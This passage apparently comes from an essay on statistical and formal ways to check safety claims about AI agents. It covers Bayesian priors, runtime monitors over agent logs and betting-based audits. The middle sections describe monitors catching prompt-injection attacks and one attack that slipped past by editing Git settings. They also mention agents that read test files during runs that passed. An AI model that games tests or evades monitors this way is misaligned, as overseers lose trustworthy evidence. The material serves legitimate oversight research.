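The method grew out of a dispute over the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) describe the dispute in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*. The reactor's main protection software was supposed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, and the regulators settled for 1 in 1,000, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. At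 one stage people seem to have reasoned that, since they were fairly confident of the 1 in 10,000 figure, they could treat 1 in 1,000 as a fact.

Bishop and colleagues worked out when that reasoning is sound. Suppose an expert has doubt x that the failure rate is below y. In the worst case, if the doubt is justified, the system always fails, so the overall probability of failure could be as high as x + y − xy. To treat 1 in 1,000 as a fact, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, which is a very high level of confidence. But a system that always fails would fail its first test, so a few demands without a failure can greatly improve the guarantee. An expert who is 99% confident that the rate is below 1 in 2,000 can at first guarantee only a failure probability of about 1 in 95. After 50 demands without a failure, the guarantee improves to about 1 in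 1,750.

### What this did for self-driving cars

RAND used no prior evidence to calculate its requirement of 275 million miles without a death. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) recalculated it with a conservative prior in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. The requirement fell to 69 million miles if the developer was 90% confident, before any road testing, that its cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers. It rose to 476 million if the developer was only 10% confident.

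The formula behind these figures is short enough to use on an agent. Let θ be the prior confidence that the violation rate is at or below some ambitious goal g, and let c be the weaker limit that the developer wants to claim. After n clean runs, the guaranteed confidence in the claim is

θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − c)^n].

In the worst case, a good agent only just meets the goal and a bad one only just misses the claim. If the claim is a failure rate of 1 in 100 and the goal is 1 in 1,000, reaching 95% confidence in the claim takes 83 clean runs when θ, the prior confidence that the agent meets the goal, is 90%. It takes 326 when θ is 50% and 569 when it is 10%. The classical test takes 299. Under this worst-case assumption, a validator with weak prior evidence needs more runs than the classical test requires, but one with strong evidence saves more than two-thirds of them.

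The conclusion depends heavily on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues had in mind simple safety subsystems that use no machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by ordinary methods. For the file-deletion promise, the equivalent would be a short program outside the model that holds every delete command until the user agrees. A person can check such a program line by line, which nobody can do with a neural network, but this reveals little about deletions that bypass the program. Zhao and colleagues concede that supporting prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from cars "remains an unsolved problem". Their 90% also looks bold in hindsight, because Waymo's rate of serious crashes is about a twentieth of the human rate, well short of a hundredfold improvement, though it covers injuries as well as deaths.

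The method is strict in other ways. A validator whose only prior belief concerns a goal of 1 in 1,000 can never support a claim of 1 in 2,000, however many clean runs follow. When violations occur, the method can also require far more evidence than a flat prior would. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, with 43 deaths on the road, supporting a claim that a self-driving car is 20% better than human drivers takes 6.4 billion miles under a flat prior and 79 billion under the conservative one.

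However, an assessment is conservative only relative to a particular claim, body of evidence and statistical model, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give the example of a monitor that decides when a self-driving car should intervene. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the log records only that one failure occurred, and not which kind, further operation without failures can restore the assessor's confidence. But suppose the log shows that the monitor missed a danger, and the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor practically never does. In the worst case, that one miss proves the monitor is bad, and no amount of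 further operation without failures restores her confidence.

The vaguer log therefore leads to the more optimistic conclusion, even though both calculations are conservative. The same could happen with a log of deletions that doesn't record whether the agent misread the user's approval or never asked for it. Salako and Muhammad also found that if the assessor has any doubt about whether outcomes are independent, her worst-case confidence eventually falls as the number of clean results grows, because a long run of them may only mean that conditions stayed easy.

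### Smuggling in the conclusion

Sceptics will object that the choice of prior determines the answer, and that the developer usually makes that choice. Littlewood and Strigini illustrated the problem with a system that must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, but has been tested for only a thousand failure-free hours. They looked for priors that would let an observer conclude from this test that the system met the requirement. One of the less demanding priors already gave the system a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, so the test raised that chance by only four percentage points.

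The same can easily happen with an agent. Suppose a developer announces, after 300 clean runs, that it is 95% confident violations occur in fewer than 1 run in 10,000. Suppose also that its prior belief was about meeting a stricter goal, a violation rate of at most 1 in 100,000. By the conservative formula, it must have been 94.9% confident of meeting that goal before the first run. The announcement would be correct, but almost all of the confidence would come from the prior belief rather than the log. With 30,000 clean runs, the developer would have needed a prior confidence of only 56%.

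Defenders of the Bayesian approach can reply that this calculation is possible only because the prior is stated explicitly. A company that releases an agent after 300 clean runs and a classical test also relies on confidence from another source, since 300 runs cannot support a limit of 1 in 10,000, but it doesn't have to state how much. Nobody has to accept the developer's prior. An outside validator can use 10% instead of 90% and check whether the claim still holds, or work backwards, as above, and publish the prior that the claim requires.

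This reply seems good but incomplete, because it depends on the evidence behind the prior. The sceptic is right if the developer's 90% rests on confidential tests and the builders' good opinion of their agent. If it rests on a permission program that outsiders can inspect, they can argue about whether 90% is justified.

### Putting numbers on AI safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to attach probabilities to part of an argument that an AI system cannot make cyberattacks meaningfully worse. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components were independent, each would need a probability of about 99.3% to give 95% confidence in the whole, while 95% for each would give only 70%.

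A full safety case has many more than seven components. Barrett and colleagues note that supporting the same claim with several different arguments might help, because the claim could still hold if one of them failed. But they doubt that developers can reach such high figures for components that depend on a judgement about the future.

To make the estimates less subjective, Barrett and colleagues used language models in a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts give separate estimates, read one another's reasons and revise. Other people can rerun a panel of models more easily than a panel of human experts. If they get the same estimate, it could still be wrong, because models trained on much the same text may share the same mistakes. Strigini and Povyakalo's point about bookmakers applies here too, since there is no long record of AI catastrophes against which to score the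 panel. Barrett and colleagues found credible numbers hard to obtain, but thought that looking for them improved the safety case.

Other recent work considers more than one prior. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes its next n tasks without a failure, and notes that what counts as a failure can be subjective. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies a set of priors to teams of AI agents and reports the range of average failure probabilities those priors produce.

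A simplified version for one agent shows how wide such a range can be. If a validator lets both numbers in her Beta prior vary from 1 to 12, then after 300 clean runs the average violation rate lies anywhere from 0.3% to 3.8%. *More Agents, More Reliable?* cautions that such a range reflects only disagreement between priors, not the uncertainty from having a limited number of runs. The most pessimistic prior, which gives the 3.8% average, has a 95% upper bound of nearly 6%.

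## The case for checking each run against a written rule

Two validators with different priors can draw different conclusions about an agent from the same 300 clean runs, but they should agree on what happened in those runs. Specialists in formal methods, who state software requirements in mathematical logic, would have the developer write the claimed property as an exact rule and have a program check every logged run against it. If 6 of 2,000 runs broke the rule, that count requires no confidence interval, prior or assumption that the runs were independent, because the program checked all of them.

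The method has roots in two older fields, runtime verification and conformance checking. In runtime verification, a program called a monitor follows a system's execution step by step and raises an alarm when the system breaks a specification (Bollig, *Runtime Verification*, 2026). The monitor needs no model of the system's inner workings, so it suits neural networks. Conformance checking comes from the study of business processes. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes it as comparing an event log with the rules the process should follow. It produces a list of violations and scores for how closely each case and the whole log conform.

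A score is the wrong output when checking a claim that an AI agent never does something. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) scores an agent's run by the weighted share of rules it obeys. With 50 equally weighted rules, an agent that breaks only the rule about deleting files gets 98%.

### A rule and a short trace

An event is one recorded action with its details, such as a deletion and the name of the file. A trace is the sequence of events in one run. Rules about the order of events usually take the form of temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The file-deletion promise becomes

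G ∀f (delete(f) → P approve(f)).

Here G means "at every step", ∀f means "for every file f", and P means "at some earlier step". The agent may delete a file only if the user has already approved its deletion. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same formula for destructive actions in general.

Suppose a user asks the agent to free up disk space, and the log contains these events:

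| Step | Event | Files approved so far | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent lists the folder | none | no violation |
| 2 | User approves deleting old.log | old.log | no violation |
| 3 | Agent deletes old.log | old.log | no violation |
| 4 | Agent deletes data.csv | old.log | violation |
| 5 | User approves deleting data.csv | old.log, data.csv | violation |

The program only has to keep a list of the files the user has approved. At step 4 it checks the list for data.csv and reports a violation, because the user doesn't approve that file until step 5. A validator who wants to accept late approvals has to write a different rule, and anyone can see the change.

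Small changes in the rule can reverse the verdict. *On the Hybrid Nature of ABPMS Process Frames* (2026) explains the "precedence" template in DECLARE, a standard language for conformance checking. The template allows B to occur only if A has already occurred. If A is any approval and B is any deletion, the trace passes, because the approval of old.log satisfies the rule for every later deletion. A rule can also include a time limit. Kekatos and colleagues tested one that lets an agent export data only if the user consented within the previous 24 hours. The same export passed when the consent was 12 hours old and failed at 48 hours.

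### Why some verdicts must be "unknown"

A monitor that watches this run live can't pass it at step 3, because the next event might be an unapproved deletion. At step 4 it can fail the run permanently. *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart) therefore uses three verdicts. A rule is true if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies it, false if every continuation breaks it, and inconclusive otherwise.

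While a system keeps running, its log can refute a claim that something never happens, but can't confirm it. The reverse is true of a claim that something eventually happens. Suppose the developer promises that the agent will eventually produce a backup. One backup in the log confirms the promise, but a log without one doesn't refute it, because the agent might still make one later.

Some rules can't be confirmed or refuted while the run continues. Suppose the agent must eventually restore every file it deletes by mistake. Even if it has restored them all so far, it might delete another and never restore it, and if a file is still missing, the agent might restore it later. Bauer and colleagues split the inconclusive verdict for rules like this into "possibly true", when nothing is outstanding, and "possibly false", when something is. The validator still has no final answer, but she knows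 which files to ask about.

The problem mostly disappears when a run ends, because the agent either restored the file by then or it didn't. Elkoussy and Perez therefore wait until the run is over to check "eventually" rules. If a crash cuts the log short, the verdict is still unknown, and the validator should report the run separately instead of counting it as a pass. Developers can also avoid the problem by adding a deadline. If the agent promises to restore a file within ten steps, the validator can check after the tenth step whether it kept the promise.

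A monitor may also return "unknown" because information is missing. Bollig's monitors may receive only some of the events, and they give a definite verdict only if every execution that fits the observations would get the same verdict. If a log doesn't record approvals, a deletion may or may not have been a violation.

### From the recorded runs to the next one

If a program checks 1,000 finished runs and finds no violation, then none of those runs broke the rule, provided that the log is accurate. To judge how likely run 1,001 is to break it, the validator still needs an upper bound on the violation rate, with all its assumptions.

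Developers can rely less on prediction by having the program check each action before it happens. Elkoussy and Perez's rules can block a tool call this way. In their tests, blocking a bad call and warning the agent improved compliance in five of seven models, although that setting let the call through if the agent repeated it. A stricter program could stop every unapproved deletion that passed through it. The claim would then depend on whether the agent could delete files another way, and a log of past behaviour would matter much less.

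*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, points out that basic temporal logic can't express a limit on an error rate over a rolling window, because it can't add up numbers. Richer languages can express such limits. Ordinary monitors can never settle some rules, so their verdict stays "inconclusive". For these rules, *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) replaces that verdict with a prediction and a confidence score.

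Probability can also help with gaps in a single log. Ghosh and André, in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Distributed Systems*, consider machines whose sensors record only some moments, and those imprecisely. Their program simulates random runs of the machine, discards any that don't fit every record in the log, and checks the rest against a safety rule. If K fitting runs are all safe, it concludes that at least a share c of all fitting runs are safe. It calculates K from

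K > ln(B + 1) / (−ln c),

where B sets how strong the evidence must be. With the default values, c = 0.99 and B = 100,000, K is 1,146. Someone who started with a flat prior over the safe share would then put the odds that it is at least 99% above 100,000 to 1.

Ghosh and André tried this on a model of a jet engine, with a log that recorded about 3% of the time steps. The program found the run probably safe in 17 seconds. With twice as much uncertainty in the records, it took half a second to find a run that fit the log but broke the rule. Such a run shows that the engine could have broken the rule and produced that log, but the actual run may have been safe. Ghosh and André nevertheless treat it as proof that the system is unsafe.

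This guarantee covers only the gaps in one recorded run, so it doesn't extend to later runs, and it requires a good simulator. The method is slower with fuller logs because fewer simulated runs match them. When the log recorded 11% of time steps, fewer than 3% of simulated runs matched, and the check took nearly four minutes. For a coding agent, the validator would have to simulate both the model and the user until they reproduced every recorded message by chance, so the method is more practical for robots and vehicles.

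### Rules on the logs of real agents

Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs from existing benchmarks through monitors. They wrote five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval for one type of risky action, such as deleting data or making a payment. One benchmark, STAC, contains 483 attacks built from steps that look harmless one at a time. Their own monitor flagged 347 of these attacks, and three other monitors flagged the same 347, a level of agreement that human or AI judges rarely reach.

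However, the rules also flagged 36 of 123 runs in another benchmark, AgentDojo, in which nobody was attacking the agent. AgentDojo users send a single message at the start and can't approve anything later, so the rule against deletion without approval flagged every deletion. Kekatos and colleagues concede that a keyword search would have given the same verdicts.

Someone also has to decide which recorded actions count as deletions or payments before the program can apply a rule. Kekatos and colleagues tried four ways of sorting the agents' tools into these categories, and the share of ordinary runs flagged ranged from 26% to 44%. All four monitors would give the same result for any one sorting, but we can't tell from their results which sorting is right.

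In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the general rule about payments flagged 11 of 25 ordinary runs and 79% of successful attacks. Kekatos and colleagues then tried a more precise rule, which flagged only payments to someone who had never appeared in the account's records. This reduced the number of ordinary runs flagged to 6, but the share of successful attacks caught also fell, to 70%.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) collects a more detailed record of events to check. An agent's own transcript may record a helper script as a single command, whatever the script does. AgentSpy runs the agent inside an isolated virtual machine and records, from outside the agent, the network traffic and system calls of the agent and every program it starts. System calls are requests to the operating system to open a file, start a program or contact another computer.

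AgentSpy reports a score for obligations, such as following the developer's guidance, because they can remain open until the run ends and may be met in several acceptable ways. A single system call that breaks a prohibition, such as a ban on reading a private key, is enough to trigger an alert.

Bühler and colleagues tested whether these records capture what an agent is doing by running 77 tasks three times each with three models. They summarised each run by the commands, files and internet hosts it used. In 92.2% of comparisons, three runs of the same task were more similar to each other than a set that included runs of another task. The test was fairly easy because, for each task, they chose the comparison task with the most different instructions.

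They also looked for behaviour that ordinary tests miss. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs had passed the task's tests. Two of them read AgentSpy's reports and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of the 88, including six in which the agent had read the test files. The two researchers agreed on all but one of these labels, but no formal rule defines "unrelated". In one of the 16, an agent checking whether citations were real searched for them on DuckDuckGo, which another reader might well consider part of the task.

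Checking the prohibitions required no such judgement. Bühler and colleagues planted malicious instructions in 25 runs, using one example from each of five categories of attack, and the agent carried out the attack in 18. AgentSpy flagged 14 of those 18, including every successful attack in four of the categories, and raised no false alerts in the 32 runs without an attack. Even if those 32 runs were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9%.

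AgentSpy missed all four successful attacks in the fifth category. In these attacks, a script added an attacker's address to the settings of Git, a tool for storing and sharing code. The change broke none of the rules because it stayed inside the agent's permitted workspace and would cause harm only if the agent later sent code to that address.

The file-deletion promise would run into the same problem. AgentSpy's general rules cover deletions outside the workspace, but many of the user's own files are inside it. A validator could add a stricter rule, but she would also have to match the system calls with the conversation, where users give their approval.

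### Two exact rules for COMPAS

The dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, is a hard test for the idea that exact rules settle arguments. ProPublica and the tool's developer, Northpointe, both had precise criteria. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) reported that the tool's predictions of reoffending were correct for 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants. Northpointe considered this kind of similarity fair. But the tool had also given a medium or high risk score to 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23% of the white defendants who did not. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe said it "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias.

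Both sides could be right about the numbers. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend and 300 of 1,000 in another. In each group, a tool flags 60% of those who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40% of those who would not have reoffended. In the second it flags 300 people, 120 of them wrongly, which is 17% of those who would not have reoffended. When groups reoffend at different rates, a tool that makes mistakes can't equalise all three measures.

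Vadlamani and colleagues describe how AVOIR, a tool for auditing fairness, confirmed both ProPublica's claim and Northpointe's, each under its own definition. Even with written rules, the two sides would therefore still have disagreed about which rule a court should care about, and no program can decide that. As ProPublica put it, judges want to know how often predictions of reoffending are right, while a defendant who would not reoffend wants to know the chance of being wrongly labelled.

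The choice of rule also affects which errors in the data matter. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a data-processing mistake that had raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorted the share of flagged people who reoffended, which was central to Northpointe's defence, but barely changed the false positive rates in ProPublica's accusation.

Neither side's rule applies to one case at a time. A single defendant's record can't violate "equal false positive rates", for example, because the rule compares groups. A program can calculate the rates exactly for the people in the data, but predicting how the tool will treat the next thousand defendants requires statistics.

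### Properties that resist formal wording

Fairness has some agreed definitions, a few of them in regulations. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that much work on AI safety instead assumes that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it". If nobody can define what makes a reply manipulative or medical advice dangerous, no program can check a log exactly for either.

Kekatos and colleagues tested five rules on R-Judge, a benchmark of agent records that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The rules flagged only 71 of the 301 unsafe records, along with 44 of the 270 safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involved harms such as leaked private information, misinformation or bad advice, which depend on the meaning of the text and could not be detected from the order of the actions.

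Defenders of written rules reply that a judge can interpret the messages while the program checks the order of events. *SoK* describes one such system, TemporalGuard, which turns each message in a conversation into simple true-or-false statements and then checks safety rules over the sequence. For the deletion promise, a language model could decide whether "fine, get rid of it" approves the deletion of data.csv, and a program could check that the approval came before the deletion.

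This reply is good when the difficult part is small, as it is here, but weaker when every message needs interpretation. If a judge mislabels 1 message in 100 and a run has 50 messages, about 40% of runs will contain at least one wrong label, although many of those mistakes won't change the verdict. The verdicts are then no longer exact, and the validator has to use statistics to estimate the judge's error rate.

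Developers can also write rules for part of a vague property. "Protects customers' privacy" is too vague to check, but they can check "never sends a customer's record to an address outside the company", which covers one serious privacy failure. Such rules catch only the failures that somebody anticipated. Bühler and colleagues could add a rule against new Git addresses now that they have seen that attack, but they would still have to anticipate other kinds of attack.

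## The case for audits that adapt as they go

A validator who finds an unexpected kind of violation will usually look for more of the same. She reads the runs where trouble seems likely, follows up what she finds, and stops when she is convinced or has run out of money. Most of this would invalidate an ordinary test of a violation rate, which requires her to fix in advance the number of runs and how she draws them. Advocates of adaptive audits think her approach is sensible and that statistical methods should allow for it.

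Violations often cluster in certain types of task, which is a good reason to target the search for them. *SafetyDrift* (2026) reports violations in all 100 of an agent's logged research and communication tasks and in 80 of 100 data-handling tasks, but in only 2 of 67 code-debugging tasks and 4 of 90 system administration tasks. A validator with time to read only 20 of these transcripts would find far more violations in the research and communication tasks than in the debugging tasks.

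An auditor may also need runs that the log doesn't contain. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied two proposed safety gates that would refuse risky commands and let the agent try again. A log of 7,200 runs was not enough to decide whether to adopt either gate, because no run in it showed what the agent does after a refusal. The researchers saved the state of the system during the original runs and restarted only the runs that each gate would have blocked. This led to the same decisions as a live test and used half as many agent calls.

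### What repeated looks do to a p-value

Researchers often check their results along the way and stop when they look good. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

Suppose a developer claims that at most 1% of runs contain a violation, and the validator recalculates the p-value after every run, rejecting the claim if it falls below 5%. One violation in the first five runs is enough for her to reject it. An agent with a rate of exactly 1% will fail this way 4.9% of the time, which is nearly the full false-alarm rate that a 5% test allows. She will also reject the claim after two violations in the first 35 runs, three in the first 82, four in the first 137 or five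 in the first 198. By run 198, she will have wrongly rejected the claim for such an agent about 14% of the time.

The problem gets worse the longer she continues. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that if she keeps checking the data without limit, she is certain to reject a true claim eventually.

### Betting against a claim

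Ramdas and colleagues describe an alternative called testing by betting. The validator starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Before she sees each run, she bets against the developer's claim. If the claim is true, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, so a large profit is evidence that the claim is false.

To bet against "at most 1%", she needs some idea of what the rate might be instead, say 5%. A violation is five times as probable at 5% as at 1%, so each violation multiplies her stake by 5. A clean run is slightly less probable at 5%, so it multiplies her stake by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. She rejects the claim if her stake reaches 20. Two violations in five runs are enough:

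| Run | Result | Stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | 0.96 |
| 2 | Violation | 4.80 |
| 3 | Clean | 4.60 |
| 4 | Clean | 4.42 |
| 5 | Violation | 22.1 |

Her stake at any moment is an e-value, a measure of the evidence against the claim so far. At a true rate of exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.96 = 1, so the bet is fair. At any lower rate she loses money on average. The bet therefore tests the whole claim of "at most 1%", although she calculated it using only the 1% limit. The bet is also stricter than the repeated p-value, because two violations are enough only if they come within the first 7 runs, and three only if they come within the first 47.

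The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) proves that, for claims of this kind, no other valid bet makes the logarithm of the stake grow faster on average if the alternative is right. If the alternative is wrong, the validator may miss a false claim. For example, if an agent's true rate is 2%, twice the promised limit, the stake of a validator betting on 5% would usually shrink. She can hedge by dividing her stake among several alternatives, such as 2%, 5% and 20%, and adding up the results.

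Betting can also support a claim. To show that the violation rate is below 5%, the auditor bets against "at least 5%", with 1% as the alternative. Each clean run multiplies her stake by 1.042, and each violation divides it by 5. Her stake reaches 20 times its starting value after 73 clean runs with no violations. A test with a fixed number of runs needs only 59, so being able to stop whenever she likes requires 14 more runs.

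She could get the number down to 59 by betting that the agent never commits a violation. Each clean run would then multiply her stake by 1.053, but one violation would permanently reduce it to zero. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and advise against it. With 1% as the alternative, she can recover from one violation if 112 other runs are clean.

### Why free stopping is safe

The French mathematician Jean Ville proved the result behind this method in 1939. If a stake starts at 1, can never become negative and cannot be expected to grow, then the probability that it *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α:

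P(the stake ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

With α = 5%, the threshold is 20. To see why the inequality holds, suppose the claim is true and the validator stops betting as soon as she has 20. Let q be the probability that this ever happens. Her average final stake is at least 20q. But choosing when to stop can't make a fair or unfavourable game profitable, so the average is at most 1, and q is at most 1/20.

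The argument holds whatever the auditor's reason for stopping, whereas Wald's sequential test needs its stopping points fixed in advance. But *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) warns that Ville's inequality does not by itself allow her to change the experiment along the way. She can switch to a different kind of task only because she places each new bet before seeing the result, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable to her if the claim were true. She therefore can't bet on a transcript she has already read.

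The same method can test the claim that an agent has not changed. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a test that gives each new prompt to both the old and the new version and scores their replies, for example for harmfulness. A small neural network, trained only on earlier prompts, bets that the two versions' scores differ. The validator decides in advance how much difference to tolerate, and rejects "no change" if the stake passes 1/α.

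Some methods that let an auditor stop at any time are inefficient. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) computes an interval for the violation rate that stays valid after every sample, and stops sampling once the interval is entirely above or below the limit. It uses a formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, so with a 5% limit and 95% confidence it needs 1,222 clean samples before it can stop, compared with 73 for the bet.

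### Two opposing hypotheses

Zhou and colleagues apply betting to a common practice that is hard to justify with ordinary statistics. People who build AI systems often test them on only 10 to 50 cases, choosing each one based on earlier results. Testers can't estimate the system's average performance from such a sample, because they have deliberately looked for hard cases. Zhou and colleagues use two null hypotheses to define what testers can learn from it.

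The *model's null* is that the system has no failure mode, meaning no reasonably common group of inputs on which its average score falls below a threshold. In the experiments, a group had to make up at least 5% of all inputs to count as reasonably common. For the file-deletion promise, one group might be requests to tidy a folder, and the average score might be the share of runs without an unapproved deletion.

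To test this hypothesis, the auditor chooses a group, draws a random case from it, and bets that the system will do worse than the threshold. If the hypothesis is true, every group meets the threshold, so no choice of group makes the bet favourable. She can therefore follow any hunch without raising the false alarm rate above 5%. If her stake reaches 20 times its starting value, she can conclude that a failure mode exists, although she may not know exactly which inputs it covers.

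If the auditor finds nothing, the system has not necessarily passed, because she may have stopped too soon. Zhou and colleagues therefore add the *auditor's null*, the hypothesis that her strategy will find a failure mode within a budget of m cases and keep choosing failing groups from then on. Rejecting it means the system has passed her audit. She tests the null by betting in the opposite direction, that the groups she chooses after the first m cases meet the threshold.

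Zhou and colleagues prove that, before case m, no valid test can reject the auditor's null more often than its false alarm rate allows, because she might still find a failure mode on the next case. But she can run both tests side by side without making either one stricter, because the two hypotheses can't both be true and she can therefore wrongly reject at most one of them.

Passing the audit implies that the system is robust only if the auditor's strategy is *asymptotically consistent*, meaning that, with enough cases, it will settle on failing groups whenever a failure mode exists. Some strategies have this property, such as those that keep sampling at random while learning to predict the scores. Even then, the two hypotheses become exact opposites only as the budget m grows without limit. The theorem doesn't show that 40 cases, the budget in the main experiments, are enough for any particular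 auditor.

### What the experiments found

In their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated whether a model answered each one correctly. They set the threshold at 85% correct. The simulated model met it in biology and physics, but in the worst version it answered only 25% to 40% of chemistry questions correctly. They repeated each audit 100 times, using at most 250 questions each time.

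An auditor who already knew that chemistry was the problem could prove it with as few as 15 to 25 questions. A more realistic auditor had to learn from the text of the questions which ones the model would get wrong. This auditor did best with a betting method that updated its estimate of the failure rate as it went and divided its stake among different guesses about when the auditor would start finding failures. It substantially outperformed fixed strategies, such as sampling evenly across subjects and levels, which often passed models that had a failure mode. No method reported a failure mode in a model that had none.

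The second experiment used a real system that reads hospital notes for information about patients' lives, such as unstable housing or drug use. Its answers agreed with human labels in 88% of 2,268 comparisons, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The system passes an 83% threshold on average, although 11 categories fall below it. The adaptive auditor had no prior information about which categories were weak, yet it sampled them far more often than the strong ones. It also rejected the model's null hypothesis more often than the fixed strategies that lacked the same information.

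Zhou and colleagues say that auditors can sometimes reach a rigorous conclusion with as few as 20 observations. This is plausible when a failing group gets most of its cases wrong, but safety promises usually concern much rarer events. To support a limit of 1 violation in 1,000 runs by betting that the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a validator needs 3,327 clean runs, compared with 2,995 in a fixed test. Adapting greatly reduces the number of runs only if she can find a group of them in which violations are common.

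She also has to sample fairly from the group she chooses. If she writes the test cases herself, or has a language model write them, Zhou and colleagues advise describing the result as applying only to those cases. A failure mode she finds this way is real, but it may affect fewer users than she thinks.

### Sampling from a finished log

A validator can ask a narrower question, about the log itself. Suppose that a company's agent completed 10,000 runs in October and that V of them contain a violation. V is a fixed number, and she could find it by having an expert read everything. If she can afford to read only n runs, she draws them at random without replacement. With N runs in the log, the probability that she finds no violation is

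C(N − V, n) / C(N, n),

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n runs from N. This is the zero-violation case of the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws from a finite population.

If 100 of the 10,000 runs contain a violation, an auditor needs to read 294 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is only five fewer than she would need if the log were infinitely large. The reduction is bigger for small logs. In a log of 500 runs with the same 1% violation rate, she needs to read 225.

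Sampling is an impractical way to support a claim of "never", even for a finished log. If only one run in a log of 10,000 contains a violation, an auditor has to read 9,500 runs to have a 95% chance of finding it.

The main advantage of this method is that the runs needn't be independent. The formula would still hold if every violation had the same cause or happened on the same afternoon, because the only randomness comes from which runs the auditor draws. However, her conclusion covers only October's log, not the agent's later runs.

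### An audit borrowed from elections

Election officials have a similar problem when machines count the votes. A *risk-limiting audit* checks the reported result against the paper ballots. The auditors draw ballots at random until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand. With a risk limit of 5%, the audit has at most a 5% chance of failing to correct a wrong result.

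In one version of this audit, the auditors bet against the hypothesis that the election was a tie. Suppose the machines counted 60% of the votes for the winner in a two-candidate race. Each ballot for the winner multiplies the auditors' stake by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If the reported count is right, the stake will reach 20 times its starting value after about 150 ballots on average. If the count is 52% to 48%, this will take about 3,800 ballots. The number depends mainly on the margin, so even a large country can check a clear result with a small sample of ballots.

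A validator could audit an automated judge in much the same way. The judge's labels would be the reported result, and an expert's reading of the transcripts would replace the paper ballots. If the judge found violations in 0.2% of runs and the developer had promised at most 1%, the expert would read randomly chosen transcripts until it was clear that the judge's mistakes could not have hidden a rate above 1%. The full hand count would be practical for a log of 10,000 runs, but not for the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched.

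*GateAudit* (Panda, 2026) uses risk-limiting audits to choose the best of several agents on a fixed set of tasks. Running every agent on every task to the end is expensive, so each agent first gets a limited number of steps per task. Runs that finish within the limit count as settled. The audit then completes randomly chosen unfinished runs until the probability of naming the wrong winner is at most 5%. On the main coding benchmarks, it needed 54% to 87% fewer full runs than a complete evaluation.

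This works only if the settled results are right, because the audit never rechecks them. Panda therefore adds a spot-check based on the hypergeometric formula. It tested this on 1,043 settled results, 2% of which had been deliberately made wrong. Without a spot-check, the audit named the wrong winner in 31.5% of trials. Checking 50 results reduced this to 8.0%, and checking 100 reduced it to 5.5%. Checking 150 detected the problem in 94% of trials, and the audit then named no wrong winner in 200 trials.

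If a check of 150 results finds no errors, it shows at 99% confidence only that fewer than 30 of the 1,043 are wrong, and in a close contest 29 errors could change the winner. Panda says the audit would have to widen its margins to allow for them. The certificate also applies to only one hardware setup. The same agents on the same 18 tasks produced different winners on two kinds of graphics processor, because small differences in arithmetic made some runs unfold differently. In Panda's live tests, the statistical stopping rule never eliminated a candidate, so the evidence for it comes from stored benchmark results and simulations.

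### The price of stopping freely

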